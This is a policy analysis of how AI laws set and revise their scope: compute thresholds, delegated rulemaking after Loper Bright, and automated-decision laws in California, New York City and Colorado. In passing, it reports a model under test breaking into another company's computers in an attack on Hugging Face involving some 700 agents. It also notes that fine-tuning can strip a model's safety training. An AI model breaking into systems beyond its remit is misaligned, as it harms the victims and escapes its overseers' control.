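The Commission's test for holding someone responsible for a model they modify is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large today. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that amount. The Commission could still pursue someone who did this, because its guidelines say the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's abilities or systemic risk. But that person could not have foreseen it from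 the compute threshold.

### Checking a company's figure

Companies estimate their own totals, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could be slightly over the 10^25 threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it must explain how it made the estimate. Companies often learn this before training begins, because they have to book the chips in advance.

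The Commission gives a second formula, based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. An inspector can compare the results of the two formulas. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second by the Commission's figures. At full speed that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its examples, it would be 5.5 × 10^25. To match the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first formula, the chips must have run at about 35% utilisation.

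Both realistic figures put Llama on the same side of each threshold, so the 45% gap between them is harmless here. But that gap is larger than the error the Commission allows. For a model near a threshold, the inspector would need the company's logs to find out how much of the chips' capacity the training run used.

When developers don't publish their training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI does this from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried the method on models whose real totals it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

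On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its power to demand documents, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), is probably the most useful for checking training compute, since testing a finished model gives little indication of how much was used. Parameter counts, chip logs and cloud bills are much better evidence, if someone in the AI Office can read them. In November, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to build the capacity to verify such declarations, including those about compute (reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). California has no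 routine inspections, so a wrong figure there would probably come to light only through a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

### How many models are over each line

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and names 22 more that may have passed that threshold. Epoch could estimate the training compute of 25 of the 33. Only two of those were above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

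Many more models have surely crossed since. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the projection of about 30 is right, California's threshold now covers about as many models as the EU's did in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Both studies rely on a database of notable models, so the true numbers are likely higher.

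If the compute threshold stayed fixed, a regulator that planned to supervise a handful of models would eventually have hundreds, many of them old. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's phrase "most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, so a threshold set in 2023 becomes outdated. GPT-4 is still above the threshold, although it is no longer among the most advanced models.

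### Where the measure has aged

The threshold also misses models that it should probably catch, because developers have learned to get more capability out of each operation. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but in Epoch's check it scored like a model that had used more than four times as much. Some of that gap may be error in the method.

Distillation and reinforcement learning have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and learns from a score. DeepSeek used a modest amount of this training to turn V3 into R1, which came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming in January 2025. V3's main run had used only a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. Both California and the EU count reinforcement learning, but the usual formula for estimating compute fits it badly, because the model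 generates many attempts that the developer may never train on.

Neither law counts the compute that a model uses once it is running. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better when they have more of it. Epoch believes that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all trained with less than 10^25 operations, yet they easily beat GPT-4 at mathematics. Running many copies of a model doesn't add to its training compute either, so the some 700 agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face would count no more toward a training threshold than one agent.

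### The defence and the alternatives

Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge their limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it, but finds it useful because it is relatively easy to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses using it as an initial filter. A company can estimate the figure before release at almost no cost. Universities and most start-ups can tell immediately that the rules don't apply to them.

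Both the EU and California use training compute only as a first filter. Crossing a threshold obliges a company to test, publish or report, but doesn't ban anything. If the filter catches a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary work. The argument for the filter is much weaker when it misses a dangerous model, because that model never reaches the second stage. The EU can at least designate such a model, but in February 2026 the Commission put off writing more detailed criteria for doing so, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

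SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, which counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, and the test spares small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet, or a developer that gives its models away, could train a model as capable as Google's and still be exempt from most of the law.

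Capability tests come closer to measuring what legislators worry about, such as whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. But they require a finished model, skilled testers and an agreed method, so they suit the second stage better than the first.

Some proposals would regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering any firm that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. Regulators would then not have to work out which of a company's models was used to train another, or how to count a merged model. In mid-2025 the EU would have had 12 developers to supervise rather than 33 models. But lawyers would argue about what counts as AI research, as they now argue about what counts as training, and the rule would not cover a small firm with one very capable model. A legislature could reasonably use a spending test for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting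 whistleblowers, and a test of the model for duties that concern its release.

### Changing the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks to the test through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't need a new statute. It has faced calls to act since at least July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany were then pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

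The choice of threshold is partly political. Epoch's list included two models from the French company Mistral, at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 that summer would have released both, along with 21 of the other 23 models for which Epoch had a figure. Better measurement won't settle whether the aim should be to supervise two models or 25.

In early 2026 the Commission had tentatively scheduled a revision for that year, according to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. By April it still hadn't committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable.

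California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt them. This leaves the decision to elected members and gives them technical advice on a schedule, which most statutes don't, but they don't have to act on it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. The government can replace the decree without going back to parliament, so it can easily update the threshold as the technology changes, but it could also easily raise it so high that the rules cover nobody.

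None of these thresholds appears to have changed by late November 2026. In 2025, the Commission took less than three months to consult on its 10^22 figure and replace it with 10^23 in non-binding guidelines. The 10^25 threshold, which carries the heavier duties, was still in place 16 months later.

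## Leaving the detail to regulators

The European Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold is a form of delegated rulemaking, in which a statute lets a regulator, an attorney general or the Commission write binding details. A legislature that delegates has to define the agency's task clearly enough for the agency to carry it out and for a judge to agree that the agency had the power to do so.

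### How an American agency makes a rule

A federal rule starts with a statute that tells an agency to regulate something. The statute has to contain an "intelligible principle", a standard to guide the agency. The Supreme Court applies this requirement loosely and recently declined to tighten it, according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Courts are stricter about questions of great political or economic importance, which Congress has to hand over explicitly. Largely because of limits like this, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

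The agency then publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites comments from anyone. After reading the comments, it publishes a final rule and explains its choices. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking, and most states have a similar procedure.

Suppose a health department proposes the 1,000-question chatbot test from the redrafting example. A children's hospital might comment that none of the questions concern children's doses. A company might comment that its supplier updates the model every week, so testing after every update would cost more than the product earns. The department may not have known either point, and it would have to address both in its explanation.

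Anyone the rule harms can sue. The judge asks whether the statute allowed the rule and whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and connected its findings to its decision. A judge who doesn't know whether 1,000 questions are enough can still notice that the department ignored the company's objection. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that procedures like these partly make up for the overseers' lack of expertise.

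### The Loper Bright ruling

For 40 years, under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges usually left the interpretation of unclear statutes to agencies. A court had to accept an agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended this deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. The lower courts found the statute unclear about who should pay and accepted the agency's answer. Six justices rejected that approach because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves, giving weight to the agency's view only as far as it is persuasive.

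Agencies keep their power over facts and policy, and Congress can still let them decide what a statute's words mean. The Court mentioned statutes that expressly let an agency define a term, let it "fill up the details", or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under such a statute, the judge checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

The ruling also makes it harder to keep rules up to date. Once a court has settled the best meaning of a term, the agency can't adopt a different one later unless Congress gave it that power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) points out. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have changed its interpretation. The majority thought this caused instability, but Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies rarely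 reversed an interpretation after a court had upheld it, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. For AI rules, even a rarely used power to change could be valuable.

Early figures suggest that the wording of the grant matters a lot. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. The agency won 16 of the 18 cases where the judge found that Congress had given it discretion, but only 4 of the 19 where the judge thought the statute was clear. It won 27 of the 49 cases where the judge had to choose the best reading of an unclear term. It also won the remaining five, because an earlier decision had already settled the point.

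The 16 wins out of 18 probably overstate what good drafting can do, since a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has already accepted much of the agency's case. The fall in agencies' overall success is also uncertain. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013, but they counted a different mix of cases. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department official, as saying the percentages had stayed "pretty consistent".

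### A weak grant and a strong one

A drafter who wants an agency's rules to survive a court challenge now has to say which terms the agency may define, expressly give it the power to define them, and state the limits of that power. The table compares two invented versions of a federal law on reporting AI incidents.

| | Weak grant | Strong grant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "A developer shall report critical safety incidents to the Secretary." | "A developer shall report each critical safety incident to the Secretary within 72 hours." |
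| Key term | No definition | "'Critical safety incident' has the meaning that the Secretary gives it by regulation." |
| Power | "The Secretary may issue regulations to carry out this Act." | "The Secretary shall define the term, and may amend the definition when the Secretary finds it appropriate." |
| Limits | None | "The definition shall include theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is injured. It shall not include a fault that affects only the developer's own systems." |
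| Timing | None | "The Secretary shall issue the first regulations within 18 months and review them every year." |

Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's computers and nobody is injured, as happened to Hugging Face. The Secretary writes a regulation that counts this as a critical safety incident, and a developer sues. Under the weak grant, the judge decides what the phrase means. If she thinks "critical" implies injury, she strikes down the regulation, and only Congress can fix the law. Under the strong grant, she asks whether the definition stays within the limits and whether the Secretary explained it. The general power in the weak grant doesn't help much because, according to the lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters, a rulemaking grant won't trigger deference on its own, but one that gives the agency some discretion can.

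The strong version imitates existing law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court cites, among other examples, a statute on nuclear plants that requires companies to report any defect that might be a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the regulator to define that phrase.

Expressly authorizing an agency to define a term takes less technical knowledge than writing the definition. The drafter doesn't have to foresee every kind of incident, but does have to guess which term companies will dispute, and to know that thieves can steal a model's weights without hurting anybody. Even with that authorization, courts can strike down a badly reasoned rule. If Congress wants violators fined, it should also budget for lawyers, because SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to the courts.

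### Whether the ruling builds expertise

Lawyers for the fishing companies argued that *Chevron* had made Congress lazy, because members could leave a hard question vague and expect an agency to answer it. Ending deference, they said, would push members to decide more themselves. Legislators would then have a reason to hire people who understood the subject. Supporters of the ruling also trust judges with technical material. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the Supreme Court had resolved complex cases without *Chevron* since 2016. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the agencies' lower success rate as a sign that the ruling is working as intended.

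Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that Congress "does not—in fact cannot—write perfectly complete regulatory statutes". Her examples included whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and how much aircraft noise is consistent with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. More drafting staff might have settled the protein question in advance, if anyone had thought of it. The noise question is partly about what people value, so she thought it belonged with an agency that answers to an elected president. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* goes further and calls the ruling a transfer of power from the elected branches to judges. The center, which favours stronger regulation, also published Goodwin and Holm's case count.

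The evidence doesn't show that legislatures become more expert because courts demand it. State courts follow their own rules on deference, which have changed over time, so Daniel Walters could compare what legislatures did under different rules. His 2024 study, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found almost no effect on legislative activity and mixed effects on the quality of drafting. At a House hearing a month after *Loper Bright*, the witnesses disagreed about much else but all said that Congress would need more and better staff to write more specific laws or oversee agencies more closely.

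The critics' case also has a weakness, since a legislature with few experts can still expressly grant an agency authority. The ruling does the most damage to old statutes, whose drafters relied on *Chevron* or did not know of it. Federal agencies mostly have to rely on these statutes to regulate AI. Christopher Walker, a co-author of the study of appeals courts, argues in *Revisiting Delegation and Time* that the Court's recent doctrines make legislating harder, and that judges may read statutes in ways that neither the Congress that passed them nor the current one would want. He proposes that Congress regularly review and renew agencies' statutes.

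### California's rules on automated decisions

In November 2020, California's voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened the state's privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. One sentence of the measure required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or influences decisions about people. The rules had to let people opt out and obtain meaningful information about the logic of a decision. The measure didn't define ADMT or specify which decisions the rules should cover and when a person's involvement would exempt software from them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an IAPP column, calls the ADMT provision essentially a placeholder.

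The measure set a deadline of July 2022. The agency began work on the subject in early 2023 and released a draft that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*. It revised the rules in May 2025, and its board adopted them 5–0 in July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The state office that checks regulations for legality approved them on 23 September 2025, more than three years late. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) mentions multiple hearings and hundreds of public comments.

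The definition narrowed over successive drafts. The 2023 draft covered software that merely helped a person decide. A 2024 version covered software that "substantially" helped, for example by producing a score that was a key factor in the decision. The final rules cover only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Hooper Lundy's *California*, a law firm's summary, also notes this change. According to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025), the agency also removed references to artificial intelligence and behavioural advertising after criticism from the public and Governor Newsom.

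A hiring tool shows the difference. Say it scores 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads the 20 best applications and picks one. The 2023 draft would have covered the tool without question. Under the final rules, the tool falls outside if a human is properly involved, which means that a reviewer:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information;
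- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The recruiter may meet this test for the 20 people whose applications she read, but probably not for the other 480, because nobody looked at anything except their scores.

This wording is much better than "sufficient human review", the phrase in the state bills that consumer groups criticised, and regulators had time to work it out over a multi-year rulemaking. An inspector must still find out what a reviewer thought about. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they overruled the software would help.

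From 1 January 2027, businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must tell people before they use it, explain how it works, and disclose on request what it did with their information. They must also offer either an alternative process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, such as for hiring tools that only assess ability and don't unlawfully discriminate. Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply only to businesses that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law on automated decisions, which involves its own rulemaking, takes effect on the same day.

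People will have waited more than six years since the vote for these protections. ChatGPT was released in that time, and nobody had to amend the 2020 sentence because of it. The agency can also change the rules without another ballot measure, and Baker McKenzie reported that the agency was already considering amendments in 2025.

### Delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines

The European Commission can add detail to the AI Act in three ways, which differ in how much power Parliament and the Council have over the result.

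With a delegated act, the Commission can change or supplement minor parts of the law itself. For example, it can add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses, but only in areas already on the list and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already there. The Commission has to consult experts from the member countries. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either stops the act, and either can also revoke the power. These are the kind of stated limits that American drafters need to write after *Loper Bright*.

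The U.S. Congress has no such veto, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in 1983. To overturn a federal rule, both chambers have to pass a resolution and then either get the president's signature or override the president's veto.

The Commission uses implementing acts to set out how everyone should apply the law. In March 2025 it used one to set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. A committee of national officials votes on a draft act and can block it. Parliament and the Council can only object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission may go ahead anyway. The Commission can also use this procedure to write common specifications as a fallback when technical standards are missing.

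The Commission's guidelines, such as those with the 10^23 figure for general-purpose AI models, aren't binding. Parliament and the Council don't vote on them, and the EU's courts can disagree with the Commission's reading of the Act. Companies follow the guidelines anyway, since the officials who wrote them also enforce part of the law.

### The Commission's record on guidelines

The Commission has usually published its guidelines just before or after the matching duties began, which has left companies little time to use them.

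| Subject | Guidelines | Duties began |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, including marking AI output | 20 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Which systems are high-risk | Due 2 February 2026, missed | Planned for 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses |

The date for transparency comes from *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026), an article in a Spanish news outlet. A company that had waited for the Commission's transparency guidelines before changing its product had 13 days to do so.

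The missed date matters most because the duties for high-risk systems are the heaviest that many ordinary companies will face, and the Act leaves doubt about whom they cover. For instance, it lists software that filters job applications as high-risk but exempts systems that perform only "a narrow procedural task". A program that ranks applicants is clearly covered, and one that converts their CVs to a common format probably isn't. It is unclear whether a program that extracts years of experience and sorts by them is covered. The Act therefore required the Commission to provide a list of practical examples six months before the duties were due to begin.

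*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Parliament and the Council then moved the start date for the listed uses back by 16 months. Late technical standards were another reason for the change. The duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, and *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) forecasts that the Act will take full effect that year. An agency that misses its deadline for guidance can therefore delay the statute too, even when the guidance isn't binding.

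### Delay, capture, staffing and control

Delay is the most common complaint about delegation, and American federal agencies offer many examples. Caputo's 2026 article describes how the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. The agency received 700,000 comments and introduced the new standard with 200 pages of explanation. If an AI rule took that long, the products it covered might no longer be on sale.

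Legislatures can be slower than agencies, however, as the 180-day limit for e-mail in the 1986 privacy act showed. A fair comparison would include how long a legislature takes to return to a subject, and often it never does. Agencies also spend some of the time writing the explanations that let judges and the public check their work. Statutory deadlines help less than drafters hope, as the examples of California and the Commission show.

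Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The changes to California's definition look like a possible case, since each one left more software uncovered. But they could equally reflect good arguments about cost, and the number of comments isn't enough to determine which. Administrative law scholars mostly reply that the procedure makes influence easier to see, because the agency has to publish its drafts and reasons, and a consumer group can compare the versions. Legislators can narrow a bill overnight without explaining themselves, as California's did with SB 53's whistleblower section. But an open comment period favours those who can pay somebody to write comments.

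Thin staffing is harder to fix. An agency without engineers has no more technical knowledge than the legislature that delegated to it, and the federal government has been cutting its expert workforce. Caputo agrees with the Court that expert government has become too hard to oversee, but thinks making agencies simpler and weaker is the wrong remedy when AI itself needs expert supervision. He suggests agencies use AI to process comments, and judges and legislators use it to question the assumptions buried in long records. He would require agencies to document and audit these systems, and to reopen a rule to public comment if a model update changed it substantially. AI could plausibly handle 700,000 comments today, but it wouldn't give an agency access to a developer's test results, and the agency might be buying it from a company it regulates. Funding staff is a more direct solution, and New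 York's new office under the RAISE Act can charge developers for its costs.

The objection about democratic control has changed since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Supporters of strong presidential control see this as an improvement, because voters know whom to blame. But when Congress delegates to a federal agency, it is now in effect delegating to the current president and the next one. Huber and Shipan found that distrust of the executive leads well-resourced legislatures to write longer laws, and *Slaughter* gives Congress a further reason to put limits and deadlines in the statute.

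## Two laws on automated decisions: New York City and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions don't apply until January 2027. New York City's law on hiring software has applied since July 2023, long enough for researchers and auditors to check whether employers obey it. Colorado's legislature passed a much broader act in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before any company had to comply.

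### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the New York bill in early 2020, and it became Local Law 144 in December 2021. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. According to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an unofficial copy of the text, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

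The council required a test for disparate impact, which occurs when a procedure selects people of one sex or race less often than others, whether or not anyone intended it. It didn't say how to measure bias, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to supply the method. The department published two drafts, held a hearing on each, and postponed the start of the law twice.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

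impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool sends on to the next stage. The department's invented example includes these four groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
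| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1. For Black men the ratio is (95/226) / (215/412) = 0.806. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Only Native American women fall below 0.8 here, but there are just 17 of them. If the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. The department therefore lets auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish its size and selection rate.

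Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This is easy to calculate, but it can miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if all of the top 20 scores belong to one group. An employer that interviews only those 20 people would interview nobody from the other group.

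Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and a plaintiff could use the published ratio as evidence.

### How the city's rule narrowed the scope

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The department's rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. The department changed the definition after its first draft "to ensure greater focus", following comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. In the final version, however, it widened the list of techniques that count as machine learning or AI.

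If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and work experience 30%, the law applies. If it raises the interview to 40% and lowers experience to 20%, the law no longer applies, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Few recruiters decide by percentages, so in practice whether the law applies depends on how the employer describes its own process.

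The rule also weakened a right that the statute seemed to create. The statute requires that the notice to candidates let them request an alternative selection process, but the rule states that employers do not have to provide one.

### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with the employers' pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might.

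The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time of the search, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The researchers then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

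The 5% figure doesn't show how many employers complied, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the rule, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer has done anything wrong. A city inspector who searches the same websites faces the same problem. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email, and their sample leaned towards professional jobs.

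The audits the students found were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in auditing told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a financial incentive to do so. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to keep a bad audit private.

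The published reports also gave applicants little help. The students often failed to find them within the half hour, and none explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% exception, mostly those for indigenous groups. The exception makes statistical sense for a single audit, but it means the smallest groups may never learn how the tools treat them.

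### The state comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

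The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could consult technical staff in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it had used neither. The 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so the city had checked only companies that had at least tried to comply.

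Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who gets no notice usually can't know that software was involved. The department nonetheless told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators itself, or to investigate all of the 17 possible violations.

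*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to look for violators without a complaint, while the comptroller concluded that the department does have that power. Local Law 144 contains no inspection power, but it doesn't limit enforcement to complaints either. The department can also issue subpoenas, according to an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so the comptroller's reading looks better.

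The department may now do more. WilmerHale reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include decisions made by algorithms. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

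Of the five tests, Local Law 144 does best on the duty, revision and being in force. Anyone with the applicant data can recompute an impact ratio, and the department can change the formula because it is in a rule. The enforcer has legal powers but has made little use of the expertise available to it. The law's worst failure is on scope, because an inspector would have to reconstruct how much weight each employer gives to a score. The department's rule caused most of that problem, and the department could probably fix it without returning to the council, since the law's phrase "substantially assist" could cover a score that counts for as much as an interview.

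### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, applied to high-risk AI systems in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. It grew out of the Connecticut bill behind the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. The law placed duties on developers, the companies that make a system, and on deployers, the companies or public bodies that use it to make decisions.

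Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments describing each system's purpose, data and possible harms. A company that completed the required steps was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this. An inspector would therefore have started with the company's documents.

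Unlike New York City's law, Colorado's act imposed a duty to prevent discrimination. But it contained no formula for measuring discrimination, and it allowed the attorney general to write rules without requiring it. A deployer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.79 could not have learned from the statute whether it had taken reasonable care.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that legislators should amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. In August 2025 the state postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as the EU later did with its own high-risk duties. Polis also convened a working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which proposed a new framework in March 2026 to replace the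 act.

Federal pressure increased in the meantime. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which created the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws, also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. The order singled out Colorado's act on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but this one threatened some states' federal broadband money.

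The AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, and in April 2026 the federal task force joined the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on 27 April with a temporary restraining order. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, xAI and the attorney general had asked for the order together and the judge accepted their request, so the order does not show that the judge found fault with the act. The attorney general could not open an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's next request to block the law. Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old act over the summer.

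Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* lists the replacement bill as under deliberation on 1 May, passed on 12 May and signed on 14 May. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

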